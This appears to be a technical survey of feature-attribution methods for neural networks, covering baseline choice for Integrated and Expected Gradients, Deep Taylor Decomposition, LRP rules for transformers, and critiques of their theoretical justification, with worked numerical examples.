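Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x')]

Expected Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average output over the baseline distribution D. That average can differ from the model's output at the mean baseline. For example, let f(x) = x², with baselines −1 and 1 equally likely, and let the input be 0. The mean baseline is 0, so Integrated Gradients with that baseline gives an attribution of 0. Expected Gradients gives 0 − 1 = −1, because the average output over the baselines is 1. For a linear model, the two methods agree, and both give feature i its weight times the difference between its value and its mean over D.

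With a finite number of draws, the total is only approximate, because randomly choosing the baselines and α adds error. Halving this error takes about four times as many draws. Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients converged more slowly than Integrated Gradients with the same number of samples. Comparing the total with f(x) minus the mean output of the baselines actually drawn isolates the error due to α, but does not show whether those baselines represent D well.

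Averaging over baselines largely removes the blindness to a single colour, because a pixel that matches one training photograph will differ from most others. But the user now has to choose a distribution of baselines, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem. Neighbouring pixels are correlated in real photographs but independent in noise. Training photographs keep this correlation at the baseline, although a point halfway along the path is still a blend of two pictures.

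The researchers tested the baselines on 1,000 photographs. When they removed the top-ranked pixels, the training data and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the attribution map, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random maps. Objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so even a random map puts the box in a reasonable place.

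Averaging can also hide differences between baselines. In the example above, the average of (6, 6) makes it look as if the two features share the credit, although with each baseline one feature gets all of it. Positive and negative attributions can also cancel. If a model's risk score rises steadily with age, a 50-year-old gets a positive attribution for age compared with a 30-year-old and an equally large negative one compared with a 70-year-old. The average is zero, the same as for a feature that the model ignores. Reporting separate averages for meaningful groups of baselines, such as younger and older patients, would reveal the difference.

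### Baseline Shapley and sampled coalitions

Shapley values, from game theory, involve the same questions about the choice of baseline. Baseline Shapley uses the Shapley–Shubik method, starting from x' and switching the model's input features one at a time. Averaging the resulting attributions over a distribution of baselines gives the counterpart of Expected Gradients.

That is only one meaning of "Shapley value" in machine learning. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sundararajan and Najmi identified four definitions that disagree even on simple examples. Some fill in missing features without regard to the features that are present, while others use only values that plausibly occur with them.

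The choice of baseline may matter more in practice than the choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley-based methods. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* cites earlier regression studies in which the two gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline. They are guaranteed to agree only for additive models, in which each feature contributes separately, and strong interactions between features can make their results differ.

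Shapley Integrated Gradients, a method by Liu and colleagues that Martino and Tschiatschek describe, combines the two approaches. It samples baselines in proportions meant to imitate Shapley's coalitions, the groups of features that are present while the rest are missing. In the example of x₁²x₂, the baseline (0, 3) can represent the coalition with only x₂, and (2, 0) the coalition with only x₁. The attributions from these two baselines average to (6, 6), which is also the Shapley–Shubik result with a zero baseline. The match is exact here because the output is zero whenever either feature is missing.

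### A test in particle physics

*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) compares a zero baseline with averages over real alternatives. The network in the study separates simulated collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks (the signal) from ten kinds of ordinary collision (the background). Its inputs are physical quantities such as momenta, masses and distances between particles.

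The researchers give three reasons to distrust a baseline of zeros. Some of the quantities can never be zero. For others, zero carries information, since an angle of zero is a particular direction. And a collision in which every quantity is zero generally doesn't correspond to anything physical.

As an alternative, they sampled about 20 collisions from each of the ten background processes, which gave 200 baselines, and averaged the attributions over them. One version weighted the processes equally, and another weighted them by how often they occur at the Large Hadron Collider. The researchers then averaged the attributions across 5,000 signal collisions to rank the features.

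Total transverse momentum ranked first with all three baselines, as expected for such heavy particles. The momentum of the lepton (an electron or similar particle) and the missing energy are also plausible top features, but neither ranked near the top with the zero baseline. Jet masses were in the top five with that baseline, although they barely separate signal from background. They also ranked too high with the equally weighted average, but much lower with the frequency-weighted average.

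Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network using only the top-ranked features. With few features, both averages led to higher accuracy and a better chance of detecting the signal than the zero baseline. The advantage disappeared as performance levelled off, at around 12 to 15 features. The weighted average was slightly better than the unweighted one.

Retraining shows which features are useful to a new network, but the original network may have used different ones. If two features carry the same information, the original may rely on one while a retrained network does equally well with the other. The researchers also removed features without retraining but found no clear pattern, probably because so many features overlapped. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the background average helps select features than that it describes the original network faithfully.

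### Baselines for text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a zero embedding as the baseline for text in 2017. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero represents a complete lack of importance. They acknowledged that a zero embedding is not a valid input, since no word has one.

The argument depends on a vector's length reflecting its importance, which may not hold in current language models. Many of them rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first layer uses it, so an embedding shrunk to a hundredth of its length can enter that layer's calculations almost unchanged. Much of the change in output may therefore occur very close to the baseline instead of gradually along the path, and evenly spaced steps can miss it.

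A padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length, has its own embedding. But models usually ignore padding during training, so this embedding may not represent an empty position. A mask token represents an empty position only in models trained to fill in blanks.

Using a minimally changed prompt as the baseline makes the comparison more specific. To find out why a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a user could take "The capital of Italy is" as the baseline and attribute the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are ordinary text, but if each country's name is a single token, only that token differs. By completeness, it then receives the entire attribution, and integration is unnecessary. The words "capital of" receive zero, even though the answer depends on them.

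Such pairs are more informative when several tokens differ, as in "Anna sold Ben the car" and "Ben sold Anna the car". The prompts also have to line up token by token, because an extra word near the beginning would shift everything after it.

### One right baseline, or one for each question?

Tan tries to find a single baseline for all of a model's predictions. Cui and Fan also want a standard baseline, but they use a black image. They compare it to the road, which people measure a car's speed against unless they say otherwise. They ignore the model's output when choosing a baseline because it is almost impossible to work back from a desired output to an input, whereas Tan searches for an input that gives a desired output.

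These two standard baselines can conflict, because a network's output for a black image may be far from neutral. Cui and Fan treat black only as a default, which users can replace when they want to compare two images.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) takes the opposite view, that the baseline is part of the task rather than a property of the model. Without one, attribution is ill-defined even for a very simple model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues that illustrates this view. Their network estimates the average global temperature from a map of temperatures, and they explained its output for 2022 in three ways.

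| Baseline | What the attribution explains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? | Broad areas in the tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | Why warmer than before industrialisation? | Land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why 0.3°C cooler than in 2025? | Small values, with no emphasis on El Niño |

The experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea of one right baseline. Each attribution explains a real difference between two outputs, and nothing in the network determines which difference a climate scientist should care about. A standard baseline is still useful when nobody has a particular comparison in mind. It also limits the risk that a user will try several baselines and publish whichever map looks best. Users who choose their own baseline can reduce this risk by writing down their question and the baseline that follows from it before they compute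 any attributions.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They ask studies to report the exact type of baseline or, if there are many baselines, the distribution and the number of samples. Other items cover the output explained, the path and number of steps, the random seeds, and any processing of the map before display, such as taking absolute values.

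Such a report can be brief. Their example for an image classifier gives the logit of the predicted class, a baseline blurred with σ = 30 pixels, a straight path with 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% relative to a calculation with 2,000 steps.

The example omits the model's output for the blurred image. Without this number, readers can't tell how much of the prediction the map explains. For a zero baseline, the report should state whether the values are zero before or after preprocessing. For an average over many baselines, it should give the mean attributions and how much the attributions vary between baselines. If another baseline suits the question equally well, the user should repeat the analysis with it and report any features whose rank or sign changes.

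## Taylor expansion at a root point and Deep Taylor Decomposition

Unlike Integrated Gradients, a first-order Taylor attribution uses only one gradient, so the result depends on the root point x' at which that gradient is evaluated. Each feature's relevance is its partial derivative at x' times the difference between its input value and its value at x'. The remainder is the part of the output that these products don't account for. Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) uses a separate expansion for every neuron because a single expansion of a whole deep network, though possible in principle, rarely works well.

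### What makes a good root point

A root point should remove the object that the network detects and change little else. In the example of the blurred building, the root point matches the photograph everywhere except at the building. The difference xᵢ − xᵢ' is zero for the trees and the sky, so they get no relevance. A black image may also have a score of zero, but it removes the trees and the sky along with the building.

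Montavon and colleagues turn this idea into an optimisation problem, searching all valid inputs ξ with f(ξ) = 0 for the one that minimises the squared distance ‖ξ − x‖². The shortest line from a surface to a point outside it is perpendicular to the surface, and so is the gradient. At the nearest root, each feature's slope therefore has the same sign as the difference xᵢ − ξᵢ, so no relevance is negative.

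If a smooth score never falls below zero, its gradient is zero at every root point, because each root point is a minimum. For example, the only root point of f(x) = x² is 0, where the slope is 0, so at x = 3 the feature gets no relevance and the remainder contains the entire output of 9. ReLU networks can avoid this problem because they reach zero at a kink, and the expansion can use the slope on the side where the output is positive.

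### Why a single expansion fails in deep networks

The remainder is a problem even when the slope is usable. Most of its terms involve several pixels at once and have no obvious division among those pixels, and Montavon and colleagues leave them out. For a ReLU network, the remainder is zero if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. But Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that these regions are tiny and that their number can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. The nearest root is therefore likely to lie in another region, where the slope may be very different.

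Finding the root also takes a lot of computation, because the search evaluates the network and its gradient many times for each image. The problem is not convex, so the search can get stuck before it reaches a root.

The search can find a root that is useless. As with counterfactual baselines, an invisible change may be enough to bring the score to zero, so the nearest root may look exactly like the original photograph. The difference xᵢ − xᵢ' then resembles faint noise instead of an object. The two requirements for a good root conflict in such cases, because the closest input with a score of zero still shows the object. The gradient of a deep network is also often noisy, even where its output is accurate.

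Moving the reference point very close to the input removes the remainder, but the output there is almost the same as f(x), so there is almost nothing to divide among the pixels. Montavon and colleagues show that sensitivity analysis, an older method that scores each pixel by the square of its derivative, amounts to a Taylor expansion at such a point, just beside the input in the direction in which the score falls fastest.

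ReLU networks without biases are an exception, because halving every input halves the output and leaves the gradient the same. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this property to find a root without any search. Scaling the input down almost to zero brings the output almost to zero without leaving the linear region, so the remainder disappears and the relevance is gradient × input. However, this root point removes the whole image, not just the object, and the gradient is as noisy as before.

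### One expansion per neuron

A single neuron computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so its root points have a short formula, which DTD uses.

1. Run the network forwards, store the activation (the output) of every neuron, and set the relevance of the output neuron to f(x).
2. Treat the relevance of each neuron in a layer as a function of the activations in the layer below, and choose a root point of this function.
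3. Expand the function at that root point. Each first-order term is the amount of relevance that the neuron passes to one of the neurons below it.
4. For each neuron in the lower layer, add up the amounts it receives from above.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the relevance reaches the input features.

The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass. Every neuron has its own root point, so one prediction can involve thousands of root points. Most are lists of hidden-layer activations, which a user can't view like a baseline image.

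Montavon and colleagues require the relevances in the resulting map to add up to f(x) (conservation) and never to be negative (positivity). They call a map with both properties consistent. If the network detects no object and f(x) = 0, every pixel in a consistent map gets zero relevance. Conservation alone would also allow large positive and negative values that cancel. The drawback of positivity is that it assumes nothing in the image counts as evidence against the object.

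If every local expansion satisfies both properties, so does the whole map. The problem therefore reduces to choosing a suitable root point for one neuron.

### The general rule for one neuron

Take a neuron with the output

r(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the bias b is zero or negative and the output at x is positive. Its root points include every point on the plane where the weighted sum plus the bias is exactly zero. To select one of them, start at x and move along a direction v until the line meets this plane:

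x' = x − t·v

Each unit of t lowers the weighted sum by Σₖ wₖvₖ, so reaching zero takes t = r(x) / Σₖ wₖvₖ. Feature i then differs from its root value by t·vᵢ. Multiplying this distance by the slope wᵢ gives the relevance:

Rᵢ = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ) · r(x)

The expansion has no remainder because the neuron is linear between x and x'. The fractions add up to 1, so the rule satisfies conservation for every direction that leads to the plane. It also satisfies positivity if no product wᵢvᵢ is negative, which means that the move towards the root never raises an input with a positive weight or lowers one with a negative weight.

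Many directions meet both requirements. Montavon and colleagues choose among them based on the values the neuron's inputs can take. The root should also be a possible input, so they need a line or segment that stays within those values and is certain to contain a root.

### The w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root is always a valid input. The weighted sum changes fastest along the weight vector, so v = w. This gives the w² rule, in which each feature's share is proportional to wᵢ².

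A neuron with weights (2, −1), a bias of −1 and the input (3, 1) has an output of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. With v = (2, −1), the sum of the products wₖvₖ is 5, so t = 4/5. The root is (3 − 1.6, 1 + 0.8) = (1.4, 1.8), and the relevances are 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 and −1 × −0.8 = 0.8.

The second feature gets positive relevance despite its negative weight. Its value at the root is 1.8, so its actual value of 1 inhibits the neuron less than 1.8 would. In an image, a dark pixel can get positive relevance for the same reason if a bright pixel in that position would have been evidence against the object.

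The w² rule can fail in hidden layers, where activations are never negative. For a neuron with weights (1, 2), a bias of −1 and the input (3, 0), the output is 2 and the nearest root is (2.6, −0.8), but no ReLU can produce −0.8. The relevances are 0.4 and 1.6, so most of the relevance goes to the inactive second input.

The z⁺ rule is for inputs that are zero or positive. It uses the root on the line from x to the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and the others keep their values. There must be a root on this line because only negative terms remain at that point, so the neuron can't be active there. The direction is vᵢ = xᵢ for positive weights and vᵢ = 0 for the rest. Each input's share of the relevance is proportional to xᵢwᵢ if its weight is positive, and zero otherwise. For the neuron with weights (2, −1), the direction is (3, 0), the root is (1, 1) and the relevance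 is (4, 0).

Pixel values have a minimum l and a maximum h. The zᴮ rule (B stands for the box of allowed values) searches for a root point by moving from the actual input towards the one that minimizes the neuron's weighted sum, where every pixel with a positive weight is at l and every pixel with a negative weight is at h. This works if l ≤ 0 ≤ h. Pixel i's share of the neuron's relevance is proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − l) if its weight is positive and to wᵢ(xᵢ − h) if its weight is negative.

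The table gives the results for the neuron with weights (2, −1) and input (3, 1), including those for two further rules.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −1) | (1.4, 1.8) | (3.2, 0.8) |
| z⁺ | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| zᴮ, values from 0 to 3 | (3, −2) | (1.5, 2) | (3, 1) |
| zᴮ, values from 0 to 7 | (3, −6) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| z | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | (4.8, −0.8) |
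| γ, with γ = 1/2 | (4.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.5) | (4.5, −0.5) |

All six results add up to 4. With the zᴮ rule, the result depends on the assumed range of input values. If the assumed maximum is 7 instead of 3, the second feature's relevance doubles, although neither the neuron nor its input has changed. The user doesn't choose a baseline here, but the assumed range has a similar influence.

### LRP-0 and the γ rule

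The z rule moves straight towards zero, so v = x and each share is proportional to xᵢwᵢ. It satisfies conservation but not positivity. For this neuron, it gives (4.8, −0.8), the same result as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

LRP-0, the most basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, uses the same products xᵢwᵢ but usually gives the bias its own share. The output of 4 then consists of 6 from the first feature, −1 from the second and −1 from the bias. The features' shares equal gradient × input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) explains that applying LRP-0 at every layer of a ReLU network without biases also gives gradient × input, the same result as a single Taylor expansion close to zero. With this rule, the layer-by-layer procedure therefore does not reduce the noise in the gradient.

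The γ rule gives positive weights more influence but still counts the negative ones. Its direction is vᵢ = xᵢ(1 + γ) for positive weights and vᵢ = xᵢ for negative ones. It equals the z rule when γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. For the example neuron, the relevance moves from (4.8, −0.8) towards (4, 0) as γ grows.

The z⁺ rule belongs to a family of rules that Bach and colleagues had already proposed. These rules weight positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. For non-negative inputs, setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. DTD derives this setting from a choice of root point.

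### The training-free relevance model

The derivation so far covers a neuron whose relevance equals its output. This holds when the network has one hidden layer and outputs the sum of that layer's activations. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above, so it isn't a simple function of the neuron's inputs. Expanding it requires a relevance model, a formula that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below.

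Montavon and colleagues propose two such models. One is a small additional network that learns to predict the relevance. It needs training, and the relevances then add up only as accurately as it predicts. The other, the training-free model, relies on an approximation. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives it in its simplest form, in which a neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive constant c:

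R = c · max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This is still a ReLU neuron, with its weights and bias multiplied by c. It has the same root points, and c cancels out of the shares. The rules for one neuron therefore apply in every layer, with the neuron's relevance R in place of its output. If the example neuron has a relevance of 12, then c = 3, and the z⁺ rule passes on (12, 0) instead of (4, 0).

For the procedure to continue, the relevance in the layer below must again be an activation times a constant. The z⁺ rule gives a lower neuron with activation a the relevance

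R = a · Σₖ (wₖ⁺ / sₖ) · Rₖ

where the sum covers the neurons k above it. The number wₖ⁺ is the weight of the connection to neuron k, or zero if that weight is negative, and sₖ is the total of all positive contributions to neuron k. The sum plays the part of the new constant. It is positive, but it isn't strictly constant, because both sₖ and Rₖ depend on a.

In the small example, the first feature has activation 3 and relevance 12, so its constant is 4. If its activation were 2, the neuron above would output 2 instead of 4 and have a relevance of 6, and the constant would be 3. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* argues that the effect is weak in a real network, because two nested sums over many neurons dilute the influence of any single activation. Sixt and Landgraf dispute that this justifies treating the sum as a constant.

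The approximation also limits which rules can be used. The w² rule can give positive relevance to an inactive neuron, as it did for the input (3, 0), but under the approximation that neuron's relevance must be zero, because it is a constant times an activation of zero. The training-free model therefore uses the z⁺ rule in all hidden layers and the w² and zᴮ rules only in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels.

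Deep Taylor Decomposition passes relevance back through pooling layers, which combine the outputs of several neurons into one number, in proportion to the activations. For layers that take a maximum, Bach and colleagues had given all the relevance to the most active neuron. The method also requires biases to be zero or negative, because a neuron with a positive bias may still be active at the end of the search segment, leaving no root there. Montavon and colleagues handle each positive bias by treating it as an extra neuron that can receive relevance.

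### The experiments of 2015

Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on images of two handwritten MNIST digits side by side. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit was a distractor from 4 to 9, which should get no relevance.

They compared sensitivity analysis, nearest-root Taylor, and DTD with the w² and zᴮ rules. All four passed the basic test of assigning most of the relevance to the correct digit, but their maps looked different. Sensitivity analysis highlighted scattered points, some at the empty border of the image. Nearest-root Taylor picked out parts of the digit but left gaps. The w² rule gave a blurred map that did not line up well with the strokes. The zᴮ rule's map was also blurred, but it was complete and well aligned.

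The methods differed more clearly in the sums of their relevances. Nearest-root Taylor lost a large part of the network's output, whereas both versions of DTD conserved it. Some of this loss arose because the search accepted the nearest point whose output was below a tenth of the original instead of continuing to zero. That accounts for at most 10% of the output, so the rest of the loss must come from the Taylor remainder.

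The results were similar for a network with two layers of detection and pooling. Nearest-root Taylor produced noisy and incomplete maps even with this modest increase in depth. DTD nearly conserved the output with the trained relevance model and fully conserved it with the training-free model. The two models produced maps of similar quality.

Conservation follows from the formulas of the w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules, so measuring it checks the calculation rather than the quality of the explanation. The evidence for the quality of DTD's maps is therefore mostly visual.

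The researchers then applied the training-free version to two large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. They used the zᴮ rule for the first layer and the z⁺ rule for the rest. Searching for the nearest root would have taken too much computation on networks this large. The maps highlight a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorcycle, and they cover both frogs in a photograph of two. When sheep stood in front of a background of the same colour, much of the relevance went to the background. In a photograph of a volcano, the relevance lay on both sides of the outline, which makes sense because detecting an edge requires both sides.

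The maps for the two networks looked very similar. Montavon and colleagues saw this as a strength because the method worked on different architectures without adjustment. The similarity could also mean that the maps depend too little on the network, a possibility that Sixt and Landgraf investigate.

A supplement to the paper compares DTD with the earlier LRP rules, which could also produce good maps but needed different settings for each network. The setting α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but it made the maps too sparse on GoogLeNet and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. The LRP maps were sharper, though, and tended to give very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers could not yet explain these advantages.

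### LRP rules on current architectures

Practitioners have since moved away from using one rule throughout a network. The 2017 guide *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* still recommended the DTD rules as the default. According to Sixt and Landgraf, a 2019 overview by the method's developers recommended a mixture of LRP-0, the γ rule and the ε rule. The ε rule is LRP-0 with a small number ε added to the denominator to prevent division by values close to zero. For convolutional image networks, a common mixture is the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output.

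Transformers need additional rules because their attention and normalization layers do not have the form of a ReLU neuron. An attention layer uses a softmax to compute weights for each token, then uses these weights to average vectors, called values, across tokens. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the layer multiplies one function of the input by another. A normalization layer divides a token's features by a measure of their overall size.

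*Playing the network backward* (2026) distinguishes two main approaches. Conservative propagation, or CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022), holds the attention weights fixed at their forward-pass values, so relevance flows only through the value vectors. AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also passes relevance through the attention weights and the softmax.

| Part of the transformer | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
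|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | ε rule | ε rule for text, γ rule for images |
| Normalization | Divisor held fixed | Same result, from an expansion at zero |
| Attention weight × value | All relevance to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Gradient × input |

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 2, has a relevance of 2. CP-LRP gives 0 to the weight and 2 to the value, while AttnLRP gives 1 to each.

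An expansion at the input itself can fail at a normalization layer. Doubling all of a token's features barely changes the normalized result, so the entries of gradient × input add up to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance ends up in the constant term. Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant, so that relevance passes through the layer unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion with zero as the reference point, by either dropping the constant term or spreading it evenly.

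The softmax has no root point because its outputs are always positive. AttnLRP therefore keeps DTD's Taylor expansion but doesn't require the reference point to be a root. Part of the output then remains as a constant, which absorbs relevance as a bias does. For example, if two tokens both have an attention score of 0, the softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. Gradient × input assigns zero relevance to both scores, so the constant absorbs all of it.

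Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules by removing parts of the input, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. A larger gap between the two output curves indicates a better ranking. On the image transformer ViT-B-16, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε rule and 6.06 with the γ rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the γ rule. The rule for the linear layers therefore mattered much more than the treatment of attention. The treatment of attention did matter for next-word prediction with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, where AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP scored 7.85.

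AttnLRP's advantage does not hold for every language model. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The grammatical subject should determine the choice, so they checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. The LRP column shows results for the version with fixed attention weights.

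| Model | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 75% | 89% |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why GPT-2 differs from the other models, given that most of the components are similar. The test also assumes that a model that chooses the right verb form uses the subject to do so, although other words in the sentence may indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural.

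Both variants are easy to program. Arras and colleagues show that it is enough to modify a few layers so that the software treats certain quantities as constants when it computes gradients, without changing the layers' outputs. Gradient × input on the modified network then equals the LRP relevance. To split a product evenly, for instance, the program treats half of it as a constant. On the smaller Llama model, this implementation ran about one and a half times as fast as the existing AttnLRP software.

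*RelP* (2025) also uses the fixed-attention approach to look for circuits in language models. Circuits are groups of internal components that produce a particular behaviour.

Conservation is still harder to achieve in transformers than in the networks of 2015. Arras and colleagues note that the tokens' relevances add up exactly to the output only if all the model's biases are zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero to test the code. A transformer also receives each token's position as well as its identity, and *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods violate conservation by ignoring the position.

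*HiLRP* (2026) aims to cover many kinds of attention without deriving new rules for each. It breaks them into four types of operation. Linear maps use the ε or γ rule, and products split relevance evenly. For normalization, gates and the softmax, the method holds the denominator or gate fixed, so it treats the softmax differently from AttnLRP. Aggregation needs no separate rule. If each operation conserves relevance, so does any combination of them. Montavon and colleagues used the same argument for stacking layers.

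## Whether the root points justify the explanation

Every rule that Deep Taylor Decomposition derives from a root point conserves relevance, even if the resulting map is a poor explanation. A stronger claim is that Taylor's theorem justifies these rules, and many later papers cite Deep Taylor Decomposition as the mathematical foundation of their own methods. Sixt and Landgraf examined this claim and concluded that the theory either reduces to a much simpler method or permits almost any result.

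### The linear-region objection

A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point is in the same linear region as the input, and such a root may not exist. For example, the only root of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is x = 0, which is on the other side of the kink at x = 1 from the input x = 2.

Montavon and colleagues hoped that expanding one layer at a time would make suitable roots easier to find. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this can't enlarge the region in which a root is valid. In the same example, let h = ReLU(1 − x) be the hidden neuron, so the output is 1 − h. The output layer has a root at h = 1, and expanding there gives the hidden neuron a relevance of 1 − h with no remainder. The next step expands this relevance as a function of x, which is again 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The kink is still at x = 1, and the region above it has no root.

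In larger networks, too, a hidden neuron's relevance has kinks that come from the layers above. The training-free model avoids this by treating the influence of those layers as a constant factor. Sixt and Landgraf accept that this could be correct within one linear region, but the procedure doesn't keep the root inside that region.

They also reject a reason for requiring biases to be zero or negative, which was to guarantee that an input of all zeros is a root. If every bias in a ReLU layer is −1, the output at zero is 0, but so is the gradient. Any input that activates a neuron has a different gradient and therefore lies in a different region.

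### Constant roots lead back to the gradient

Suppose that each layer's root point stays the same for all inputs in a linear region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that DTD then gives feature i the relevance

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − xᵢ')

where x' is the root point in the input layer. With x' = 0, this is gradient × input.

The result follows from the chain rule. A hidden neuron's relevance is a slope times a − a', where a is its activation and a' is its value at the root. To pass this relevance to the layer below, DTD has to differentiate this product. If a' is constant, its derivative is zero and only the slope remains. The slopes of successive layers then combine into the ordinary gradient of the network, so the final relevance does not depend on the hidden roots.

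Using the same root throughout a linear region would be convenient, because each region would need only one search. The theory allows the root to jump at the boundary between two regions. But the result is then as unstable as the gradient, and DTD was meant to be more stable.

### Varying roots permit almost any result

Under the w², z⁺ and γ rules, the root point a' depends on the input a. The derivative of a − a' therefore includes the derivative of a', which the theory does not restrict. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one could justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots that depend on the input.

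The small network f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) illustrates the problem. At the input (3, 1), x₁ adds 3 to the output and x₂ adds 1. If the hidden activations are h₁ and h₂, we can choose (k·h₂, −k·h₂) as the root of the output layer for any k from 0 to 2, because the two values add up to zero.

1. Expanding the output at this root gives the hidden neurons relevances of h₁ − k·h₂ and (1 + k)·h₂.
2. As functions of the input, these relevances are x₁ − k·x₂ and (1 + k)·x₂.
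3. The first is zero at (k, 1), and expanding it there gives (3 − k, 0).
4. The second is zero at (3, 0), and expanding it there gives (0, 1 + k).

The final attributions are (3 − k, 1 + k), which is (3, 1) for k = 0, (2, 2) for k = 1 and (1, 3) for k = 2. Every expansion is exact and the attributions always sum to 4, but when k = 2 the feature that contributed less gets most of the credit.

For positive k, the root contains a negative activation, which no ReLU can produce. Excluding such roots would leave only (0, 0) in this network, which gives the sensible answer. However, this restriction often leaves many roots to choose from. A neuron with weights (2, −1) and bias −1, for example, has roots at (1, 1), (1.5, 2) and infinitely many other points with positive coordinates. Sixt and Landgraf add that the γ rule can itself produce roots outside the permitted range.

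Smooth activation functions don't solve the problem either. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), resembles a ReLU but has no kink, so a root would not have to stay in a particular linear region. But a Taylor expansion at a distant root may need many higher-order terms to be accurate. In addition, each layer's relevance contains a derivative, which the next step of the recursion differentiates again. With n layers, DTD would therefore involve derivatives up to order n, and it is unclear how such long chains of derivatives behave.

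### A test of the roots

Sixt and Landgraf checked where the roots lie in a network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per hidden layer. They gave it random weights and non-positive biases. They did not train it, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and computed the root points for LRP-0, the w² rule, the z⁺ rule and the γ rule with γ = 1. They then compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. The gradients must be equal if the root is valid, meaning that it lies in the same linear region as the input. Because points in different regions can also have equal gradients, the test may overestimate the share of valid roots but cannot underestimate it.

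The share should have been 100%, but no rule reached that. For the γ rule, it was 38.70%. The network output for 13.85% of the γ rule's roots was exactly the same as for the original input, so the difference between these roots and the input can't explain the prediction.

We can't infer much about trained networks from the percentages. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because they have far more linear regions. The test also doesn't measure whether the maps are useful, but it shows that we can't trust them on the grounds that the underlying Taylor expansions are exact.

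### Why positive rules ignore the chosen class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the z⁺ rule produces almost the same map whichever class the user asks about. For one photograph, the image network VGG-16's map for "Persian cat" was practically identical to its map for "King Charles spaniel".

This happens because the z⁺ rule divides relevance into shares that are never negative. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. The explanations of the two classes start with relevance (1, 0) and (0, 1).

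| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 4 | (0.5008, 0.4992) | (0.4992, 0.5008) |

Each layer mixes the relevances, so after four layers it hardly matters which class the explanation started from. Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we write the shares in each layer as a matrix, the backward pass multiplies these matrices. A long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the layers above can change the overall scale or sign of the map, but not its pattern.

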